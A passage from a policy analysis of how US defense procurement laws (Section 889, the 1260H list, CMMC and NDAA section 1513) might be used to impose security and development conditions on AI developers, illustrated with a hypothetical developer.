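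- If Alder Federal has its own offices and network, it can truthfully say that it does not use covered equipment. The Nairobi office does not affect its eligibility.
- If Alder Federal's email and payroll depend on a company network in which the Nairobi equipment is an essential component, Alder Federal is itself using a system that uses covered equipment. Part B then blocks the contract, unless an exception or waiver applies.
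- If the Pentagon's prompts go to Alder's servers through Huawei switches, the service that the government is buying relies on covered equipment. Part A prohibits the purchase, whichever company owns the switches.
- If Alder signs the contract itself, Part B covers all of Alder, including the Nairobi office. Alder could avoid this by moving the office into a separate Kenyan company, provided that Alder did not use that company's network.

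Steptoe anticipated the second case when it suggested that shared computer systems within a corporate group might matter more than the formal definition of the contractor. Separating those systems can be expensive, so a large company may find it easier to remove the equipment everywhere than to prove that its federal subsidiary never relies on it.

Commercial pressure also spreads the ban beyond the companies it legally binds. A contractor must consider the services it uses as well as the equipment it owns, so it has to question its suppliers. The law firm Wiley wrote in *Section 889 of the 2019 NDAA is Looming, Creating Compliance Challenges* that companies which had never sold to the government were getting hard questions about their networks from customers that did. These suppliers were free to refuse, but they could lose the customer.

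The same corporate structure would weaken a condition on how companies develop AI. If a clause required "the contractor" to test its models for dangerous capabilities during training, Alder Federal could sign it without changing anything, because it trains no models. To reach Alder, the clause would have to cover affiliates or require the tests for any model delivered under the contract. The second approach resembles Part A and would work whichever company trained the model, but Alder could still skip the tests on models it sells only to private customers.

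### Huawei's lawsuit

Huawei sued the United States in March 2019 in the Eastern District of Texas, where its American subsidiary had its headquarters. It argued that section 889 was a bill of attainder, a claim Kaspersky had lost the year before. It also argued that Congress had denied it due process and had taken over the work of the courts and the executive by judging Huawei's guilt.

Huawei had a stronger case than Kaspersky in one respect. Kaspersky could still sell to everyone except the federal government, whereas Part B also discouraged thousands of other companies from buying from Huawei for their private business. Those companies could still legally do so, but they would lose their federal contracts.

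Judge Amos Mazzant rejected all of Huawei's claims in February 2020. He treated section 889 as a decision about how the government spends its money, and reasoned that no company has a constitutional right to federal contracts. He also found that the burden on Huawei was not severe enough to count as punishment, given that Congress had a plausible security purpose.

The decision supports Congress's power to use federal contracts against a supplier's private sales, but it is only one trial court's ruling. Mazzant also ruled six months before Part B took effect, so he had no evidence of how many contractors would drop Huawei. Huawei challenged the law as the maker of a banned product. A contractor that objected to giving up its own equipment could not argue that the law singled it out, because Part B applies to all contractors alike. An AI developer facing a general condition on its training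 methods would have the same difficulty and would need another legal argument.

### Why the ban was workable, and what an AI rule would lack

A contractor can usually determine fairly definitely whether its equipment is banned under Section 889, because the ban depends on who made the parts, not on whether the network is safe enough. The government publishes the manufacturers' names, and the contractor can usually identify the maker of a switch or camera from its label, its invoice or a physical inspection. Some cases are harder, such as a camera sold under another brand.

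A contractor can also replace the equipment. Other manufacturers sell switches, radios and cameras, and after installing them the company mainly has to watch what it buys next. Its own product usually stays the same, so most American contractors had to pay for new hardware but did not have to change how they did business. Replacement can be harder abroad, as the FAR Council recognized when it asked companies what they would do in countries where covered equipment is common and alternatives may not exist.

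The government also had alternatives. If one uniform maker kept its Huawei switches, the Army could buy from another. An agency can credibly threaten to refuse a supplier when several bidders can do the work and at least one of them complies.

Section 889's approach would partly carry over to a ban on a specific input to AI development. Congress could bar agencies from buying from any company that trains models on a named manufacturer's chips. Chips are physical goods with purchase records, and developers can buy them elsewhere, although supplies are limited and software written for one chip may need work to run on another. A ban on using DeepSeek's model anywhere in a company would be harder to enforce, because an employee can download the weights without creating a purchase record.

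A rule about the development process would have much less in common with section 889. Suppose a clause required every contractor to test its new models for dangerous capabilities and to delay release if the results were bad. The developer would have to repeat the work for each model instead of just replacing a part, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether the tests were good enough. The rule would also affect what the developer sells to all its customers and when, so the developer would have far more reason to resist it than a warehouse owner has to resist replacing a brand of network switch.

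The Pentagon would also have fewer alternative suppliers if a developer refused the clause. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their models have different strengths. If all of these companies refused, the Pentagon would have to drop the clause or do without their best models.

The largest difference is in how compliance can be checked. A search of purchase records can find a Huawei switch, but it cannot show whether a developer tested a model properly or interpreted the results honestly. The government would need its own or independent evaluators with access to the model to check that. The FAR Council's rule for section 889, by contrast, expressly excuses contractors from an audit.

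## The Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies

Section 889 banned equipment from five Chinese manufacturers. Section 1260H of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 at first only required the Pentagon to publish the names of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. For several years, a listed company could still sell to any American customer, including the Pentagon. Congress later turned the list into a purchasing ban, in stages. The years before the ban give some evidence of what an official label does on its own.

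### Who decides, and on what grounds

The Secretary of Defense must publish the list every year until the end of 2030. According to the Department of War's *NDAA Section 805 Inquiries*, its Office of Industrial Base Policy researches the companies. The Deputy Secretary made the final decisions for the 2026 list.

A company qualifies for the list if the Chinese military or certain other state bodies own it, control it or are affiliated with it. It also qualifies if it is a "military-civil fusion contributor", roughly a civilian business that contributes to China's defense industry through its ties to the state. In either case, it must also do commercial business and operate directly or indirectly in the United States.

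Congress widened the definition of a contributor in December 2024. Judge Garcia explains in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) that a company can now count as one because of an affiliation with SASAC, the commission that oversees China's state-owned companies. The "Single Champion" title, which the Chinese government gives to favored manufacturers, can also qualify a company.

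The same amendments required the Pentagon to publish its reason for each listing, but the reasons are very short. For Tencent, the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) says only that the company is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese military. For Alibaba, it cites an indirect affiliation with SASAC and an affiliation with China's industry ministry. The notice does not describe these affiliations, so readers cannot tell whether they involve, for example, a weapons project or a minor shared investment.

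The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that Section 1260H itself did not specify any immediate consequences for a listed company. Americans may generally still do business with companies on the 1260H list, but not with those on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list.

### The AI companies on the list

The first list, in 2021, had 47 entries. The law firm analysis in Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of War Expands Section 1260H List* counts 134 in January 2025 and 188 in June 2026. The current list covers much of China's AI industry:

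| Part of the industry | Listed companies |
|---|---|
| Models and cloud computing | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud |
| Chips | SMIC (processors), CXMT and YMTC (memory), Huawei |
| Servers and data center equipment | Inspur, Sugon, Innolight |
| Image recognition and surveillance | CloudWalk, Yitu, Hikvision, Dahua |
| Robots and drones | Unitree, DJI |

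DeepSeek is not on the list, although Congress has banned its models by name. Neither is Moonshot.

The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025 and did not issue another list for 17 months. On February 13, 2026, it posted a notice adding Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Lists Alibaba, Baidu as Aiding China's Military* (2026). The notice also appeared to remove the memory chip makers CXMT and YMTC.

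The Pentagon finally released the list on June 8, adding Alibaba and Baidu and keeping both chip makers. In Mondaq's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities To The 1260H List*, the law firm WilmerHale counts 17 new parent companies and 48 new subsidiaries. The Pentagon also removed ten entities because it determined that they did not operate in the United States. It released the list a few weeks after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. The timing does not prove that diplomacy delayed the list, but the Pentagon has never offered another explanation for the delay.

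### How section 805 turned the list into a purchasing ban

Section 805 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 has two stages:

- **Direct ban, from June 30, 2026.** The Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a contract with a listed company or a company under its control.
- **Indirect ban, from June 30, 2027.** The Pentagon may not buy goods or services from anyone if they include goods or services that a listed company produced or developed.

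Wifcon's *Prohibition of the Department of Defense Procurement* reproduces the law that Congress passed in 2023 and amended in 2025. The law exempts components, intelligence activities and, like section 889, roaming and similar services. It also exempts contracts signed before each ban begins, even if the Pentagon later renews them. Unlike Part B of section 889, it does not stop a contractor from using a listed company's products in its own business.

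The most important exception for AI covers components, which are items supplied as part of a larger product. If an American company sells the Pentagon a server containing CXMT memory chips, section 805 allows the sale because the chips are components. The semiconductor ban in the NDAA for fiscal year 2023 will close part of this gap when it takes effect in December 2027.

Models are harder to classify. Suppose an integrator builds an intelligence analysis tool on Qwen, the family of models whose weights Alibaba publishes, and offers it to the Pentagon in July 2027. Alibaba developed the model, so the indirect ban seems to apply. The integrator could reply that the model is a component of the tool and therefore exempt. That argument is plausible for a small model that sorts documents inside a large software package, but much weaker if the model performs nearly all of the tool's functions.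 Selling access to the tool as a service weakens the argument further, because the definition of a component refers to items and products. The integrator might also argue that free weights are not "goods", but a cautious integrator would avoid the uncertainty by choosing another model.

A contractor that cannot comply in time can ask for a waiver. The contractor must give a compelling justification and a plan for removing listed companies' products from its own systems ("the systems of the entity"). Read literally, the plan requirement goes further than the ban, which covers only what the Pentagon buys. A waiver can last until the Secretary determines that adequate suppliers exist outside China.

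Other laws now use the same list. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) explains that DHS may not give listed companies contracts or grants, and that the Department of Energy may not give them certain kinds of support. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 also uses the list to identify biotechnology suppliers that federal agencies must avoid. Each new law adds a penalty for every company already on the list, and no one has to reconsider whether the original evidence justifies it.

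### June 30, 2026

The direct ban had little visible effect on the day it began. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) had predicted this because the list included companies such as Chinese cloud providers and car makers, few of which were selling to the Pentagon.

Officials were more concerned about the indirect ban. The Pentagon opened a website with instructions for waivers, and Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, urged contractors to apply early. He warned that waiting until 2027 would be "a painful process for everyone" (Federal News Network, *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect*, 2026). He also acknowledged that many firms unknowingly deal with companies connected to the list.

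A third restriction began on the same day and had a much faster effect. Section 851 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company that hires lobbyists who also work for a listed company. The ban extends to the contractor's parent and subsidiaries. The Pentagon's implementing rule added little detail to the statute, and Covington's *Regulations Issued for New Restrictions on Defense Contractors Retaining Outside Consultants* (2026) criticizes the rule for leaving contractors with open questions.

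The Business Times' *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting* reports that lobbying firms had to choose between their Chinese and defense clients, and dropped the Chinese ones. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*, citing Reuters, reports that Alibaba ended its relations with dozens of lobbyists. Congress had made lobbying for Alibaba a risk to the lobbyists' other clients without forbidding it.

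On October 26, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the government to stop enforcing this restriction against Alibaba. She found that Alibaba would probably succeed in its First Amendment claim. The amendment protects free speech and the right to petition the government, and Alibaba had lost opportunities to put its case to Congress and federal agencies. The order is preliminary and leaves Alibaba on the list, but it suggests that the government's freedom to choose its suppliers does not let it use contracts to cut off a company's political advocacy. That limit could also matter to an American AI developer.

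### What the label does on its own

Tencent's shares fell by about 7 percent in Hong Kong after the Pentagon listed it in January 2025. The ban on direct Pentagon contracts with listed companies was still almost 18 months away, and Tencent had no significant Pentagon business to lose. In February 2026, shares of Alibaba and other companies moved sharply in response to a notice that the Pentagon withdrew within minutes. It is very unlikely that investors were reacting to lost military sales in either case.

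Holland & Knight describes two ways a Section 1260H listing may lead to further restrictions affecting a company and its business partners. The listing may suggest that the company is a military user in China, and American exporters face restrictions on selling certain technology to such users. It also makes the company more likely to appear on a separate Treasury list that bars Americans from investing in it.

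Customers may also react to a company's listing. DJI, the Chinese drone maker, told the D.C. Circuit that one of its largest American contractors and another major client had stopped buying from it after it was listed. It also said that several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But Garcia noted that DJI was still the market leader, and cited testimony that it held 90 percent of the global consumer market. States also had other concerns about Chinese drones, so the list probably does not explain all of their bans.

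Banks have been less cautious. CATL, a battery maker that the Pentagon listed on the same day as Tencent, raised more than $4 billion in Hong Kong in May 2025. JPMorgan and Bank of America helped sell the shares, although the chairman of a congressional committee had urged them to withdraw. However, CATL excluded investors in the United States from the offering.

These cases suggest that the label quickly raises doubts about a company but does not reliably drive away its business partners. By the autumn of 2025, Tencent's shares were trading well above their earlier price. A share price fall on the day of an announcement reflects investors' fears, and companies describing their losses in court have an interest in making them sound large. Neither kind of evidence can separate the label's lasting effect from trade tensions and other influences on Chinese technology companies.

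The effect of being listed also depends on whether a company's business partners expect further government action. Lobbying firms dropped Alibaba when keeping it threatened their defense clients, whereas CATL's banks faced political criticism but no legal penalty. In 2026, customers of Anthropic, an American developer, had to make a similar judgment.

### What the Pentagon has to prove

Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, was the first company to beat a Pentagon listing in court. The Pentagon listed it in January 2021 under section 1237 of the NDAA for fiscal year 1999, the forerunner of section 1260H. The consequences were more serious then, because an executive order barred Americans from investing in listed companies. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing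 in March 2021 because these facts were not substantial evidence of a tie to the military. Many consumer electronics companies invest in the same technologies. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list in May.

"Substantial evidence" is a lower standard than it sounds. It means evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion. On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit accepted a single news article as enough to show that DJI received help from the Chinese state. The article said that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center" and that such centers enjoyed subsidies and tax breaks. The court considered the Pentagon's inference reasonable even though the article did not show that DJI had collected any particular payment under the program, and the agency had recognized 1,636 centers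 in all.

DJI also objected that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same recognition. The court rejected this objection as well, partly because nothing suggested that the Pentagon had considered those companies and decided not to list them.

DJI won on one point. The Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributed to China's defense industry, and it had blacked out its entire explanation. The trial judge had upheld the finding using only the public record. According to DroneLife, the appeals court held that the judge should not have replaced the missing explanation with other information and arguments from government lawyers. It sent the case back so the judge could examine the classified explanation. The Pentagon may therefore keep its reasons secret from the company, but a court must be able to review them.

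Those reasons must also be factually sound. In August 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked enforcement of the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug research and manufacturing company. The Pentagon had claimed that SASAC indirectly owned WuXi and that the company was indirectly affiliated with the military and a defense technology agency. Boasberg concluded that all three grounds were factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

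Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, won on procedural grounds four days after the DJI ruling. It argued that the Constitution entitled it to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the Pentagon listed it. To have that right, a company must show that the government damaged its reputation and also either took away a legal right or largely shut it out of its trade. DJI had argued only that the label shut it out of its trade, which its large market share contradicted. Hesai pointed to its automatic exclusion from government contracts, and the same judge, Garcia, agreed that this was enough, without requiring Hesai to name a contract it wanted.

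Section 805 thus made the list more damaging but also helped companies challenge it. The Pentagon objected that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to the Chinese state. Garcia answered that the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do so. The Pentagon can still list a company without notice if it shows a specific need. Otherwise it must disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company respond, though it may then list the company anyway.

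Garcia drew this rule partly from earlier cases about American contractors, including one about a dairy company that lost its government business after officials questioned its integrity. A domestic AI developer could therefore make the same argument if officials publicly called it a security risk and formally excluded it from contracts.

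## Cybersecurity certification and its extension to AI developers

The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules set a standard that contractors must meet, unlike bans on Huawei equipment or DeepSeek's models, which depend on who made the product. The Pentagon spent more than five years building the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a system in which outside assessors check whether contractors meet that standard. It suspended the outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become widespread. About seven months earlier, Congress had told the Pentagon to extend its cybersecurity rules to its AI suppliers and their model weights.

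### Why the Pentagon stopped taking contractors' word

The clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires contractors to protect defense information on their own computers. Most of this is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law or government policy requires or permits agencies to protect. Engineering drawings of a missile part are a typical example. The contractor must meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These include limiting who can log in and monitoring for intrusions. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* lists further duties under the clause, including reporting cyber incidents, preserving images of the affected systems and passing the clause on to certain subcontractors.

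The clause did not require anyone to inspect a contractor's systems before it won a contract. A company accepted the clause by signing, and one that skipped the security work could underbid a competitor that had done it. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords. From late 2020 contractors had to report a score, but they still calculated it themselves. A company starts at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement it fails, so the result can be negative.

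Three settlements under the False Claims Act illustrate how unreliable this was. In the largest, two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that they knowingly billed for work between 2018 and 2024 without the security their contracts required. Consultants had told ILC in November 2018 and again in September 2024 that its systems lacked dozens of controls, which would have produced scores of -59 and 21. ILC also allegedly stored defense information with a cloud company without ensuring that it met the government's security baseline. ILC did not admit liability.

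Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* lists two smaller settlements, $4.6 million from MORSE Corp and $875,000 from Georgia Tech Research Corporation. According to the Justice Department, MORSE reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant later calculated the true score as -142, but MORSE did not correct its report until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena. The department alleged that a cybersecurity laboratory at Georgia Tech worked on Pentagon contracts without running antivirus software. The university had also reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist.

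Whistleblowers brought all three cases, and ILC's former director of cybersecurity will receive $2.35 million. The government did not have to show that hackers had stolen anything. But ILC's alleged violations lasted almost seven years, so the threat of triple damages had not been enough to make the company fix its systems.

### How certification was meant to work

CMMC requires a contractor to show that it meets the standard before it wins the contract. The Pentagon introduced the program in 2020 with five levels. In November 2021 it cut the levels to three and let more companies assess themselves, and it then spent almost four years writing the rules, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*.

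The level depends on the information the contractor handles. Federal contract information (FCI) is the least sensitive kind. It covers most nonpublic information that the government provides, or that a contractor generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service.

| Level | Information protected | Security requirements | Assessor in the original design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 | The company itself, every year |
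| 2 | CUI | 110 | An accredited private assessor, every three years; for a few companies, the company itself |
| 3 | Certain CUI that needs stronger protection | More than 130 | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years |

Older clauses already applied the requirements at the first two levels to contractors, so the main change was who checks compliance. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), the Pentagon expected 35 percent of its suppliers to need an outside Level 2 assessment and only 2 percent to qualify for a Level 2 self-assessment. The figure for Level 3 comes from SecurityMetrics' *CMMC Basics* (2026).

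A company that falls somewhat short at Level 2 can receive a conditional status but must close the gaps within 180 days. A company official must also affirm every year that the company still complies, or its status lapses. Each affirmation gives the government a new statement to rely on in a False Claims Act case.

The requirements also apply to subcontractors that handle protected information. If a contract requires an outside assessment, every subcontractor that handles CUI under it needs one too. A subcontractor that receives neither FCI nor CUI needs no CMMC status.

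The final rule (Federal Register, 2025) exempts awards solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are products a company sells to the government in the same form it sells in quantity to the public. A developer that licenses an unmodified copy of its model to the Pentagon might qualify, but a version built for the Pentagon would not. Access to a model over the internet is a harder case because it is arguably a service instead of an item. Section 889 has no such exemption.

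### The phase that did not start

The Pentagon planned to introduce the program in four phases. Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 became a condition of new contracts on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow on November 10, 2026, and Level 3 assessments in November 2027. From November 2028, the program would have covered all relevant contracts.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended all phases of CMMC after the first. MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed high costs, a severe shortage of assessors and complicated deadlines for driving small businesses out of defense work. Program offices may no longer require an outside assessment, even if they want one. The Department of War also told officials in a memorandum to remove the requirement from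 existing contracts. On September 3, a class deviation made the suspension binding on contracting officers, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). The second phase was still suspended when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the program on November 18.

*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS, counts 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC* estimates that up to 70,000 contractors might need them. Spread over three years, that would mean about 37 assessments a year for each assessor, and more if they work in teams, as they usually do. Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026) claims that many assessment organizations had had open slots for months because contractors were not ready, though Magna5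 has an interest in this explanation because it sells help with getting ready. Its claim is still compatible with the figures above, since companies that were putting off the work would not have booked an assessment until the deadline forced them to.

There is no reliable public count of certified companies. An undated page from Lowerplane, a vendor, gives about 1,042, or 1.4 percent of the contractors it considers within the program's scope. Even if the true number is several times higher, most companies that needed an outside assessment could not have obtained one by November 2026.

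The Small Business Administration estimated that a small firm would pay about $593,800 for certification with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to August Schell's *CMMC Phase II Suspended*. On these figures, dropping the outside assessor saves only about a third of the cost, because contractors must still meet the same 110 requirements. The head of a five-person company told a House hearing that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and an assessment, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

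The Pentagon's consultation also suggests that assessors were only part of the problem. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which relays reporting by Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 responses. Companies often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Much of what they complained about is the cost of security that their contracts had required for years. Some contractors had presumably put off the expense until they faced an assessment. Still, Davies said that more than half of respondents supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

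Witnesses at the hearing said that government officials mark information as CUI inconsistently, which adds to the cost because a supplier may have to secure a whole package of documents when only a few need protection. The Pentagon's task force has proposed clearer marking. It has also discussed restarting the second phase for a narrower group of companies, but the Pentagon had not approved any of these options by late October.

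Some large contractors have kept the requirement for their subcontractors without the Pentagon making them do so. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that in a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, an assessment company, only 23.3 percent of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors, while 39.5 percent had not decided. Redspin profits from certification, and its respondents may favor it more than most contractors do. But prime contractors have a reason to want proof, because they depend on their suppliers to protect the information they send them.

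For everyone else, the Pentagon has gone back to self-assessment, with some inspections by government officials. Lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026) argue in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* that this may expose contractors to more liability, since the government will rely more on contractors' own statements. That risk is real but falls mostly on contractors that a whistleblower reports, often years later.

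### Why a training cluster may fall outside CMMC

CMMC applies to a contractor's systems if they process, store or transmit FCI or CUI in the performance of a contract. The most valuable data on a machine shop's network may well be the Pentagon's drawings, whereas a frontier developer's most valuable asset is its own model, which usually contains no government information.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer from the Huawei example, wins a contract to adapt its model for Navy mechanics. The Navy sends repair manuals marked as CUI. A small team at Alder keeps them on a separate network and uses them to test the model's answers. That network has to meet the 110 requirements, but the computing cluster used to train the model does not, because the training took place before the contract and used data unrelated to the government.

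The security requirements protect the manuals and the copy of the weights on the team's network, but not the identical copy on the training cluster. Anyone who steals either copy can run the model without Alder's usage policy or safety filters, and can retrain it for other purposes.

Alder has a good reason to keep things this way. Contractors commonly confine CUI to a small part of their network so they have fewer systems to secure and assess. This is sensible if the aim is to protect the Navy's manuals, but it gives the developer no reason to improve the security of its training cluster.

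Two changes to the contract could bring in more of Alder's systems:

- **Training on the manuals.** The cluster would then process CUI. The new weights might also reproduce passages from the manuals, so a careful company would treat the weights themselves as CUI.
- **Developing a new model for the Pentagon.** The weights might then count as FCI, because Alder would have generated them for the government under a contract to develop a product. But that would only require the 15 basic safeguards of Level 1, which would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

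The situation is similar when people use Alder's model over the internet. If the Pentagon buys the service directly, separate federal rules for cloud services cover the systems that receive the Pentagon's prompts. A defense contractor that wants to send CUI to the service must first ensure that Alder meets a security baseline equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, a standard from the government's program for approving cloud services. These rules can protect the weights on the servers that answer prompts, but not the copies that Alder keeps for research.

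### What section 1513 adds

Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 addresses this gap by ordering the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework. *CMMC for AI?*, a law firm article (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, 2026), calls this an important first.

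The section protects "covered artificial intelligence and machine learning technology". This means an AI system that the Pentagon acquires, together with all the associated components involved in developing and deploying it. The definition names five kinds of component:

- source code;
- numerical parameters, including model weights;
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system;
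- the data used in its development;
- software for evaluating the system's trustworthiness.

CMMC would cover these things only if they contained government information or shared a system with it, whereas Section 1513 covers them because they are part of a product the Pentagon buys.

The duties fall on a "covered entity", a company with "a contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology. "Other agreement" includes the other transaction agreements that frontier developers signed in 2025. The Pentagon would have to add the security requirements to those agreements separately, which the section allows through its reference to "similar action".

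The framework must address insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data (data an attacker has altered to change a model's behavior), tampering, and the exposure or theft of AI systems and data. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Security must be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole or altered the system.

Congress wanted the strictest rules for the most capable models, so the framework must give priority to systems that would most interest highly capable attackers. Its top tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government systems that handle intelligence, military command and weapons. This could require a developer to restrict which researchers can reach the weights, isolate some computers from the internet and guard its data centers against intruders. These measures would cost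 far more than an assessor's fee, and much of the cost would come from slower research.

The section also gives the Pentagon reasons to be lenient. The Pentagon must tailor the requirements narrowly, consider their costs and benefits, and weigh any slowdown in AI development against the security gained. A developer could cite each of these provisions to argue for a weaker rule. The Pentagon may be receptive, since it cited speed when it suspended outside assessments. Its concern for small businesses, however, would not help a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

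### The link to CMMC and the missing deadline

The Pentagon must, "to the maximum extent feasible", build the framework as an extension of its existing cybersecurity programs, including CMMC, and draw on NIST's standards. Ferraro and colleagues read the section as an instruction to put the framework into CMMC, but the feasibility qualification lets the Pentagon use another program if CMMC proves unsuitable.

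CMMC in its suspended state would be a weak basis for protecting model weights. Section 1513 sets no penalty and does not specify who should check compliance. If the Pentagon added the new requirements to CMMC as it now operates, developers would assess themselves. Self-assessment failed at ILC and MORSE, even though the requirements there were older and better understood. Theft of weights can also go unnoticed because the developer still has its own copy.

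Restoring the outside assessors would not be enough either. They know how to check a company's systems against SP 800-171, but protecting a large training cluster from a foreign government calls for different skills. A three-year certificate would also be a poor fit for a developer that may train several generations of models in that time. Davies has similarly criticized CMMC in general for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time.

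The only fixed deadline in section 1513 is for a status update to the congressional defense committees, due within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The section sets no date for finishing the framework or amending the DFARS. The framework must include a plan with timelines and milestones, so the Pentagon sets its own schedule. Section 1512 is stricter about the Pentagon's internal use of AI, requiring a security policy within 180 days and a report by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025).

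Section 1513 does not require the Pentagon to publish its update to Congress. The CMMC requirements on the Department of War's website after the July suspension still cover only FCI and CUI, and none are specific to AI systems or model weights. On October 27, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud services can operate on classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the study will examine security approvals and whether the DFARS adequately supports buying these services. The study could influence the rules for models that the Pentagon runs on those networks, but it is not about the security of developers' training clusters.

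### Models that the Pentagon does not buy

Section 1513 does not directly cover a model that the Pentagon has not acquired. If Alder sells the Pentagon one model and keeps a more capable one for its own research, the definition does not cover the second model's weights. Foreign spies may want the second model more, but this section would not require the Pentagon to make Alder protect it.

If the Pentagon buys a model, the section probably covers the commercial copies of that model too. The definition includes the acquired system's weights, without limiting them to the copy the Pentagon uses, and components from the system's development, which mostly happens before any sale. Alder could argue that "narrowly tailored" requirements should apply only to systems that serve the Pentagon, but this reading would defeat the purpose of a rule against theft, since a thief could take the same weights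 from Alder's commercial servers.

The research model may also benefit indirectly. If Alder trained both models with the same source code, data and methods, it would have to protect those to secure the model it sold. Securing the whole training cluster would probably be easier than separating the two projects. A requirement tied to one product would then protect much of the company's most sensitive work, although Alder could avoid this by moving its research to another cluster.

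Distillation raises a harder problem. Suppose the Pentagon buys a small model that Alder trained on the outputs of its larger, unreleased model. Section 1513 covers those outputs because they are data used in the development of the acquired system. It arguably also covers the larger model's weights, as a component "involved in the development" of the smaller one, although the larger model is not part of the product. The Pentagon would be wise to settle the point in the contract clause.

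Coverage also depends on the route of sale. If Alder's model reaches the Pentagon only through a cloud company and an integrator, Alder has no agreement with the Pentagon and is not a covered entity. The weights are still covered technology, because the Pentagon has acquired a system that contains them, but section 1513 does not expressly require a flow-down clause that would bind Alder, though the Pentagon could add one. Without such a clause, the integrator would have to protect weights it may never have had access to, and Alder would have no duty to the Pentagon to guard them.

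## Company-wide conduct rules imposed through contracts

The Pentagon's security rules protect government information or products that the Pentagon buys. Presidents have also used contracts to change how companies treat their workers, which has much less to do with any particular purchase. One such order lasted almost sixty years, and courts blocked another within three months.

### Executive Order 11246

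President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. It required agencies to include in nearly every contract a clause forbidding the contractor to discriminate by race, color, creed or national origin. A 1967 amendment added sex. Contractors also had to take "affirmative action", meaning active steps to ensure equal treatment in hiring, pay, promotion, training and layoffs.

The clause in *Executive Order 11246* (1965; National Archives text) covered all of a contractor's facilities, so a company that made Army boots in one factory had to follow the same rules in its other factories. The Secretary of Labor could exempt facilities that were entirely separate from the contract work. The clause also applied to subcontractors.

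The government could check compliance far better than it later could under section 889. Contractors filed reports with employment statistics and had to open their records to investigators, and workers could complain to the Labor Department. The Secretary could publish violators' names, cancel their contracts and bar them from new ones until they changed their policies. He had to try persuasion before canceling a contract and offer a hearing before barring a contractor from new ones.

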